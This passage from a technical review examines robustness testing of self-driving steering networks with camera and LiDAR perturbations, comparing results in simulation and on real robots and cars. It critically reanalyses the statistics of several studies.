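Here $\tilde{x}$ is the perturbed version of image $x$. The search looks for perturbations that make $f_1$ large and $f_2$ small. It discards a perturbation if another is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one. For example, it discards a perturbation that changes the turning speed by 0.25 with 1,100 pixels if another changes it by 0.30 with 900. It still keeps one that changes the speed by 0.20 with only 400 pixels. The program keeps at most 20 perturbations.

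The rover doesn't move during the search. The search optimises the network's output on fixed images, and $f_1$ ignores the direction of each error. A perturbation that would turn the rover left in half the images and right in the other half scores as well as one that would always turn it left. In the made-up lane-keeping car described earlier, errors that alternated between left and right were almost harmless. The search also doesn't use images from a rover that has started to drift, which state-adaptive testing would include. After the search, Sohail and colleagues tested each surviving perturbation in closed loop, running it twice in the Gazebo simulator to see whether the rover left the track.

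### What the pixel map added

They compared four versions of the search and ran each one 30 times. The success rate is the share of a search's surviving perturbations that took the simulated rover off the track.

| Search | Images used for each candidate | Pixel map | Median success rate | Median time per search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 51 | No | 53.85% | 63 minutes |
| Evolutionary, one image | 1 | No | 50.0% | 49 minutes |
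| Evolutionary, many images | 51 | No | 57.5% | 76 minutes |
| Evolutionary, many images, guided | 51 | Yes | 70.0% | 99 minutes |

Comparing four methods in pairs takes six tests, so the researchers lowered the threshold for significance from 0.05 to 0.0083. The search guided by the pixel map had a significantly higher success rate than each of the others. The difference between optimising on one image and on many had a p-value of 0.05, which isn't significant at the lower threshold. Neither of the evolutionary searches without the map differed significantly from the unguided search. The experiment therefore provides much stronger evidence for using the pixel map than for optimising on many images.

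Even the evidence for the map is weaker than it looks. Several of the published p-values match a calculation with 60 results per method, which means that each of the 30 searches counted twice because of the two simulator runs. Two runs of the same perturbations aren't independent. With 30 results per method and the same effect size, the comparison between the guided and unguided many-image searches would have a p-value of about 0.02, above the threshold. (Averaging the two runs would reduce the noise, so a proper reanalysis might still find a significant difference.)

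The success rate also depends on the size of the surviving perturbations, since a search that keeps more large ones will usually cause more failures. A second score, the hypervolume, accounts for this because it is higher when perturbations cause failures quickly and with few pixels. A single perturbation that takes 40% of the longest failure time and half of the largest number of pixels would score $0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.3$. The guided search had a median hypervolume of 0.73, compared with 0.68 for many images without the map, 0.69 for one image and 0.65 for the unguided search. Only its advantage over the unguided search was significant.

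### Sixty perturbations on the real rover

The guided search produced 600 perturbations, and Sohail and colleagues chose 60 of them for the real rover. Thirty had taken the simulated rover off the track, ten quickly, ten slowly and ten in between. The other 30 had been harmless in simulation. Ten of these changed a low number of pixels, ten a medium number and ten a high number. Each perturbation got one run on the rover. Pairing that run with each of the two simulated runs gives 120 comparisons.

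| | Real rover left the track | Real rover stayed on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated rover left the track | 58 (true positives) | 3 (false positives) |
| Simulated rover stayed on the track | 28 (false negatives) | 31 (true negatives) |

Precision is the share of simulated failures that also happened on hardware, and recall is the share of hardware failures that the simulator predicted:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{58}{58 + 3} \approx 0.95 \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{58}{58 + 28} \approx 0.67$$

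A failure in simulation was therefore a good reason to expect one on the rover, but a safe run in simulation was very weak evidence that the rover would be safe too. Of the 59 simulated runs that stayed on the track, 28 (47%) used perturbations that made the real rover fail.

The 86 hardware failures in the table correspond to 43 of the 60 perturbations, or 72%. Predicting failure every time, without any simulator, would have given a precision of 0.72 and a recall of 1. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number, would have been 0.84, higher than the 0.79 that Sohail and colleagues report for the simulator. The simulator was useful for picking out perturbations with a 95% chance of failure from a group in which 72% failed.

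The recall depends on how the researchers chose the sample. They took equal numbers of perturbations that failed and didn't fail in simulation, but about 70% of the guided search's perturbations fail there. If the failure rates in the table hold for the full set, the recall would be about

$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.95}{0.7 \times 0.95 + 0.3 \times 0.47} \approx 0.82$$

If only 10% of the perturbations fail in simulation, the same calculation gives a recall of 0.18. The 95% and 47% figures don't depend on that share, so they are more useful to another tester than the recall.

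The 120 comparisons also aren't independent, because each hardware run appears in two of them. The 47% would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points if it came from 59 independent runs, but it comes from about 30 separate perturbations, so the margin is closer to 18 points. With one run per perturbation on the rover, the results don't measure how often the rover would fail if the test were repeated. After each recharge or reconnection, the rover had to complete two laps without a perturbation before the tests continued, which makes a fault in the robot itself a less likely cause of the failures.

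A bigger problem is that the two tracks had different shapes. The simulated track was a large oval with long straights, while the real one was U-shaped, with tighter turns and shorter straights. A rover that drifts slightly on a straight may have time to recover, but the same drift in a tight bend can take it over the line. Some of the 28 false negatives could therefore be due to the track's shape rather than to the difference between simulation and hardware. Sohail and colleagues chose different shapes to check that their method works on more than one layout. That is a reasonable aim, but simulating the U-shaped track would have separated the effect of track shape from the effect of moving to hardware.

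Perturbations that failed sooner in simulation also tended to fail sooner on the rover, with a correlation of 0.617. The paper bases this on 27 perturbations, but its p-value of $2.5 \times 10^{-7}$ corresponds to 58 pairs. With 27, the p-value would be about 0.0006, still strong evidence of a relationship. The correlation may be lower across the full set of perturbations, because the researchers deliberately included the fastest and slowest failures, and a wider spread usually raises a correlation.

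The rover experiments used only perturbations from the guided search, so the evidence that guidance helps comes only from simulation. Even on the rover, the perturbations were digital noise added to the camera's images. Real dirt on a lens would look different, and nobody has tested whether it would have the same effect.

### A small car on a copy of its own track

In an earlier comparison, *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) avoided the problem of different tracks by building the simulated track from a photograph of the real one. They used the Donkey Car, the same kind of radio-controlled car as in their later study of offline and online testing, and matched the virtual camera to the car's camera. Three steering networks (DAVE-2, Chauffeur and Epoch) then drove 642 single laps with perturbed images, half of them in simulation.

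Most of the perturbations were ordinary image corruptions, in 19 types and five strengths. The others were adversarial patterns, computed from each network's training images to push the steering left or right and added to the camera images during the drive. The table gives the total number of laps without a failure across the three networks.

| Perturbation | Laps in each environment | No failure in simulation | No failure on the real car |
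|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 60 | 15 | 17 |
| Blur | 75 | 21 | 13 |
| Weather effects | 60 | 4 | 7 |
| Brightness, contrast and saturation | 45 | 18 | 7 |
| Reduced image quality | 45 | 30 | 35 |
| Adversarial patterns | 36 | 4 | 14 |

Stocco and colleagues conclude that corruptions cause more failures on the real car and adversarial patterns cause fewer. The totals for corruptions only narrowly support this, with 206 failures on the real car and 197 in simulation. The whole difference comes from blur and from changes in brightness, contrast and saturation. With the other three types of corruption, the real car did slightly better. But its failures were more serious. In 191 of the 285 laps with corruptions, the real car left the track and couldn't get back, compared with 152 in simulation.

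For the adversarial patterns, they suggest that real images vary more and contain more noise, which makes a precise pattern less effective. Differences between the networks may also explain the result. Each design had one version trained on simulated images and another trained on real ones, so the patterns in simulation and on the real car attacked different networks. Chauffeur accounts for eight of the ten extra laps without a failure, which may be due to something particular to its two networks.

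Stocco and colleagues found that no adversarial pattern did more harm on the real car than in simulation, and they infer that simulation alone is enough for testing such attacks. The LeoRover results are a reason for caution, since many perturbations that were harmless in simulation made the real rover fail. They don't directly contradict that inference, because the rover's perturbations were random noise in well-chosen places, somewhere between an ordinary corruption and a fully optimised pattern.

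Safe runs in simulation predicted safe real runs more reliably for the Donkey Car than for the rover. Of the 86 Donkey Car tests that succeeded in simulation, 25 (29%) failed on the real car, compared with 47% for the rover. The matching tracks may explain part of this difference, but the robots, networks and perturbations also differed.

Stocco and colleagues found a way to choose which of those 86 tests to repeat on hardware. They ran the network many times on each simulated image with some of its units randomly switched off, and measured how much the steering angle varied. A large variation suggests that the network is uncertain. Repeating only the tests with above-median uncertainty would have cut the hardware runs from 86 to 42 and caught 21 of the 25 failures, compared with about 12 for 42 tests chosen at random. They report the missed failures as 5%, which is four out of all 86 tests,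 but four is 16% of the 25 failures.

This method could suit the LeoRover well, because its simulator raised few false alarms but missed many failures. Sohail and colleagues didn't measure uncertainty, so we don't know whether the method would have found the 28 missed cases.

### Separating the images from the physics

A simulator can misrepresent what the camera sees or how the robot moves. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, separated these errors by adding two kinds of test between pure simulation and a real drive. In one, a real Donkey Car drives around a room while its network receives only simulated images. Motion-capture cameras near the corners of the track measure the car's position, and the simulator renders the view from that position. In the other, the network receives real camera images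 with simulated obstacles drawn into them.

The steering network, a DAVE-2 design, was trained on real images to follow the lane and avoid obstacles. The table shows its failures out of the total number of runs.

| Scenario | Simulation | Real car, simulated images | Real car, real images with simulated obstacles | Fully real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacles on straights | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
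| Obstacles on and just after a bend | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Simulation predicted failures on the bend that never happened in reality, and it missed failures in the unfamiliar room that happened on every real run. The simulated car also turned left too tightly, with a turning radius 0.81 m smaller than the real car's 1.79 m. But the network still failed every run on the bend when it
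drove the real car using simulated images, so the images must have been the main problem there.

Tests of a second driving system, which detects obstacles with a depth sensor and a clustering program instead of a neural network, support the same conclusion. The system failed in four of eight real runs on the bend and in none of eight simulated runs. When the researchers gave it the true positions of the obstacles, it did not fail in either environment.

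The samples are small, and Lambertenghi and colleagues acknowledge that the simulator's graphics, which were not especially realistic, may have widened the gap. The close match between the last two columns is also less impressive than it looks, because the network saw real images in both, apart from the obstacles. The combined test still needs the real car and a real room. Its main practical advantage is that the car can't damage itself by hitting a simulated obstacle.

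### Combining simulators

Hardware tests are slow, so researchers have also tried combining several simulators to get better predictions. In *Two is Better Than One*, Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues (2023) ran lane-keeping networks on the same generated roads in two general-purpose simulators, BeamNG and Udacity. For each group of similar roads, they multiplied the two failure rates. If a network fails on 90% of the roads in one simulator and 50% in the other, the combined value is 0.45, and it is zero if the network never fails in one of them.

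In four of six cases, the combined value predicted failures better than either simulator did alone. However, the failures it predicted were in a third simulator, a virtual copy of the Donkey Car. Biagiola and colleagues justify using the copy with earlier evidence that its steering angles match those of the real car. *Mind the Gap!* also found that match, but the cars' positions on the track, which determine whether a car fails, differed.

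*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* compares simulators during the search, running each new road in more than one simulator before choosing what to try next. A failure counted as valid if the network failed in all three of the study's simulators. On average, 70% of the failures its method found were valid, compared with 65% for the method of Biagiola and colleagues and 47% for a search in one simulator. None of these tests used a physical car, so the 70% isn't comparable with the rover's precision of 0.95.

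Both methods favour failures on which the simulators agree. This reduces false alarms, but the LeoRover's simulator produced only three false alarms and missed 28 failures. If two simulators each caught 67% of the hardware failures and their misses were independent, counting a failure in either one would raise the recall to about 89%. Counting only failures that occur in both would lower it to about 45%. The gain would be smaller for two simulators with similar graphics, because they would probably miss many of the same failures. Counting failures in either simulator would also produce more false alarms, but each would only lead to an unnecessary run on the rover.

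## A full-size car: the same perturbations at three levels of testing

In July 2026, researchers reported tests of a full-size Volkswagen Passat that drove itself along a 450 m public street at 20 km/h, past parked cars. They perturbed its camera images and LiDAR readings (LiDAR measures distances with laser pulses) in 72 ways. They applied these perturbations first to a recorded drive, then on the car's own computers with replayed data, and finally to the live sensors while the car was driving. In this section, "robustness" refers to the whole car, except in the tests on recorded data.

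The researchers tested two driving systems. One is a steering network of the DAVE-2 design, as in the billboard tests. The other is a modular LiDAR system that groups nearby laser points into objects by geometric clustering, plans a path around them using a map, and steers along that path. The LiDAR system's failures show how well component-level errors predict system-level failures, but they are not evidence about the robustness of neural networks, because its perception doesn't use one.

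| Level | Measure | Camera perturbations | LiDAR perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded drive | Change in steering angle, or share of detections kept | 41 | 31 |
| Car's computers, replayed data | Processing time | 41 | 31 |
| Live sensors on the street | Whether the car completed the route | 36 | 20 |

(The paper's text counts 42 camera perturbations, but its results table lists 41, which also fits the total of 72.)

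### The recorded drive

The recording lasted 128 seconds and contained 3,840 images and 640 LiDAR point clouds. The researchers applied each camera perturbation at five severities and each LiDAR perturbation at three, for a total of 298 tests.

For the camera, they calculated the mean squared difference between the network's steering angles on the perturbed and the original images. The angles are in radians at the steering wheel, so a value of 1.0 corresponds to a typical change of 57 degrees there, or about 4 degrees at the front wheels if the steering ratio is 15 to 1. Only eight perturbations averaged more than 1.0 over the five severities.

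Large changes on single images were much more common, but averaging over 3,840 images hides them. All but one of the 41 perturbations changed the angle by at least a sixth of a turn of the steering wheel on at least one image, and 17 changed it by more than half a turn.

For LiDAR, the tests measured the share of originally detected objects that the system still detected with the perturbation applied. The most harmful perturbation reduced this share to 23% at its worst severity, but 14 of the 31 perturbations never reduced it below 90%.

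### Too slow to run live

The camera delivers a new image every 33 milliseconds and the LiDAR a new point cloud every 200. If a perturbation takes longer than that to compute, the car reacts to old data, and the test measures the effect of the delay as well as that of the perturbation. The slowest camera perturbation took an average of 290 milliseconds, during which the car would travel 1.6 m. Two published snow effects for LiDAR took 22 and 36 seconds per point cloud, and in 36 seconds the car would travel 200 m, almost half the length of the street.

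The researchers excluded five camera and eleven LiDAR perturbations from the road tests for this reason. These included two of the three most harmful LiDAR perturbations in the recorded data, and the fifth and seventh most harmful camera ones.

The researchers also wrote simpler versions of rain and fog that took less than 2 milliseconds on average. These removed more detections than the slow versions, which the researchers consider an advantage. But a crude rain effect that removes too many laser points would also remove many detections, and it would exaggerate the danger of real rain.

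### On the street

Each road test started at the highest severity. If the car completed the route, the researchers moved on to the next perturbation, and if it failed, they tried a lower severity. They did 119 runs in total, or about one for each combination of perturbation and severity. Failures included collisions, leaving the road, and turning too sharply or not sharply enough. A run also failed if the steering swung so violently at the start that the car couldn't set off.

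At the highest severity, 15 of the 36 camera perturbations and 16 of the 20 LiDAR perturbations caused a failure. The researchers conclude that offline results are only a limited guide to driving, citing perturbations like those in the table, which they identify by code. The offline error is the mean squared change in steering, averaged over the five severities.

| Perturbation | Offline error | Result at the highest severity |
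|---|---|---|
| C-B-VII | 0.10 | Collision after 96% of the route |
| C-D-II | 0.10 | Turned too sharply after 72% of the route |
| C-B-II | 0.23 | Turned too sharply |
| C-F-III | 0.65 | Completed the route |
| C-E-IV | 0.65 | Completed the route |
| C-C-VIII | 0.80 | Completed the route |

Some of these contrasts are weaker than they look. C-B-VII had almost the same offline error at every severity, yet the car crashed near the end of the route at the highest severity and completed it at the second-highest. With only one run at each, the difference could easily be luck. The unperturbed network completed all three of its runs in a later experiment, but three successes are consistent with a failure rate of up to 63%. C-B-II is a better example, because the car failed at three severities in a row.

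C-E-IV is misleading for another reason. Its offline error fell as the severity rose. The car completed the route at the highest severity, so the researchers never tested the car at the lowest severity, where the offline error was largest.

As a group, the camera results follow the offline errors fairly well. All six perturbations with an average offline error above 1.0 caused a failure on the street, as did 7 of the 17 with errors between 0.11 and 1.0 and 2 of the 13 with errors of 0.10 or less. The researchers report a rank correlation of 0.56 between offline error and failure rate.

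They also found no overlap between the five worst combinations of perturbation and severity offline and the five worst on the street. But with one run per combination, a failure rate can only be 0% or 100%. About 36 camera combinations tie at 100%, so any choice of the "worst five" among them is arbitrary.

The LiDAR results are harder to predict from the recorded data. At their worst, L-B-II and L-B-III each left about 65% of detections, but only L-B-III made the car fail. L-C-III never reduced detections below 94%, yet the car failed at all three severities. The researchers saw parked vehicles briefly disappear from the system's view and reappear, which may have kept the planner from settling on a path. A vehicle missing from 4% of point clouds disappears about once every five seconds, and one badly timed gap may be enough to cause a collision.

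### Large offline errors that did no harm

In Ul Haq and colleagues' simulator study, large offline errors almost always came with a safety violation. C-C-VIII seems to contradict this. At its worst severity, its mean squared error was 1.88, which corresponds to a typical change of 79 degrees at the steering wheel. With the same assumed steering ratio, that is about 5 degrees at the front wheels, twice Ul Haq and colleagues' 2.5-degree limit for the average error.

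But the two studies measured different things. Ul Haq and colleagues compared the network's angle with the correct one, while the Passat researchers compared the network's angle on the perturbed image with its angle on the original. If the correct angle is 0 and a perturbation changes the output from 0.5 to −0.1, the second method records a change of 0.6, even though the error has fallen from 0.5 to 0.1.

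The two studies also defined failure differently. Ul Haq and colleagues counted a violation when the car was about 1 m from the lane centre, whereas the Passat could deviate by more than that and still complete the route. It averaged 1.11 m from its normal path with C-C-VIII and 1.27 m with C-F-III. But the unperturbed network averaged 1.18 m on the full route in the later experiment, so the perturbations may not have caused these distances, and the Passat might have failed a strict 1 m rule without them.

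The result also depends on what counts as a "large" offline error. Seven of the perturbations tested on the street had an offline error above 2.0 at their worst severity, and all seven caused a failure. Lowering the limit to 1.0 adds four perturbations, two of which were harmless. These figures suggest that Ul Haq and colleagues' finding may hold for the Passat if the limit is high enough, although it is easy to find a limit that works after seeing the results.

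The location of the errors probably explains some of the rest. The camera failures clustered in five places, including the start and a stretch in the middle where the car turned too sharply, turned too little or drifted into parked cars. A small steering error beside a parked car may leave less time to recover than a larger one on an open stretch, but an average over the whole recording doesn't account for location.

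### A catalogue is not a search

Every perturbation in the Passat tests came from a fixed catalogue, at severities chosen in advance, whereas an adversarial search would have used the network's response to choose the next perturbation. A completed run is therefore weak evidence of worst-case robustness. Even if the car copes with random noise at the highest severity, an optimised pattern of the same size may still make it crash.

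A failure from a catalogue is easier to interpret, because blur, noise and fog occur on roads. However, 15 failures from 36 perturbations does not estimate how often the car would fail in use, because the perturbations were not weighted by how common they are. Catalogues also contain effects that no driver would meet, such as swapped colour channels.

PerturbationDrive, the software library from the 2025 benchmark of image perturbations, applies such a catalogue in simulators. For the benchmark, Lambertenghi and colleagues trained a DAVE-2 network in each of two simulators to control steering and speed. They then tested each perturbation on ten roads at five severities, which made 50 runs per perturbation in each simulator. Without perturbations, both networks completed every road. The table shows how often they did so with some of the perturbations.

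| Perturbation | Udacity simulator | Donkey Car simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Sideways shift | 20% | 64% |
| False colours | 24% | 82% |
| Snow | 30% | 96% |
| Contrast | 90% | 52% |
| Increased saturation | 68% | 46% |

Lambertenghi and colleagues attribute the differences to the simulators' physics. The Udacity simulator models wheel friction, while the Donkey Car simulator moves the car directly as commanded. But the networks also differed, so the experiment can't separate the two causes. Some failures had little to do with steering. With increased saturation, all 27 failed runs in the Donkey Car simulator failed because they exceeded the 200-second time limit, which an offline test of steering angles would not have predicted.

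### Adding a search to the catalogue

*PerturbationDrive* (Leonhard, Lambertenghi and Stocco, 2026) describes a newer version of the library that can search for harmful combinations of roads and perturbations. Its evolutionary search varies the number of turns in the road, their average sharpness, and the type and severity of the perturbation. It scores each simulated run by the car's average and largest distance from the lane centre, the time until failure, and whether the car completed the road. By default it tries up to 7,500 combinations, each for 30 seconds of simulated driving. The same number of runs on the Passat's street at 20 km/h would take a week of non-stop driving.

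An evolutionary search works best when a small change to a test has a small effect on the result. Types of perturbation have no natural order, so Leonhard and colleagues ranked 49 of them by how badly they affected driving in 2,450 simulated runs. The search can then replace one type with a neighbour in the ranking. In the benchmark, however, false colours were among the most harmful perturbations in one simulator and fairly mild in the other, so neighbours in a combined ranking may have very different effects on a particular car.

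The library can also confine a perturbation to the pixels that matter most to the network, as the rover's search used a pixel map to place its circles. Neither option optimises individual pixels. The evolutionary search looks for the worst combination of road and catalogue entry, so it still covers a much smaller set of perturbations than all images of a given visual similarity. Leonhard and colleagues report no results for this search, so it is unknown how many more failures it finds than raising the severity of each perturbation in turn.

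### Retraining for real weather

The Passat researchers also retrained the steering network on the original training images plus one perturbed copy of each, with a random type and severity. They then drove the full route with both the original and retrained networks, three times in each condition. This time the disturbances were real, including mud and raindrops on the windscreen.

| Condition | Original network | Retrained network |
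|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3 of 3 completed | 3 of 3 completed |
| Wet road | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Mud | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Sun glare | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Raindrops | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

In the four difficult conditions, the retrained network completed all 12 runs, and the original network completed one. If the runs were independent, chance would produce a gap this wide about once in 100,000 experiments. Runs in the same glare aren't fully independent, but the researchers alternated between the networks, so a change in the weather probably doesn't explain the gap. This is much better evidence than *DeepTest*'s retraining experiment with artificial fog and rain.

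It is less certain that the perturbations themselves caused the improvement. The retrained network also had additional training and stayed closer to the normal path even in normal conditions, averaging 1.02 m from it compared with 1.18 m for the original network. A third network with the same amount of extra training on unmodified images would have shown how much of the gain came from the extra training alone.

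The 2025 benchmark had shown a similar improvement in simulation, where retraining raised the number of completed runs from 34 to 73 out of 98 across seven kinds of weather. (The published percentages fit 14 roads per condition, although the paper mentions 15.) The largest reported gain was from 5% to 85%, in dark, overcast conditions, but the 5% is probably a misprint for 50%, because seven failures on 14 roads would give a completion rate of 50%.

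That experiment combined two remedies. The network drove using perturbed images while a conventional controller recorded the correct commands, much as an expert does in DAgger, so the new training data contained both perturbed images and positions that the network's own mistakes had led to. The retrained network also steered less smoothly in most conditions, whereas on the Passat, average steering became smoother in every condition except mud.

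All the Passat's camera results come from one simple network, which the researchers trained and tested on the same street. They trained it in autumn and tested it in winter, with different cars parked along the road, so it couldn't rely on an exact memory of the scene. But it could still have learned the order of the bends and the look of the buildings, so the retrained network might do worse on an unfamiliar street in the same rain. The researchers also didn't run an adversarial search on the retrained network, and training on random noise gave the handwritten-digit networks described earlier almost no protection against optimised perturbations.
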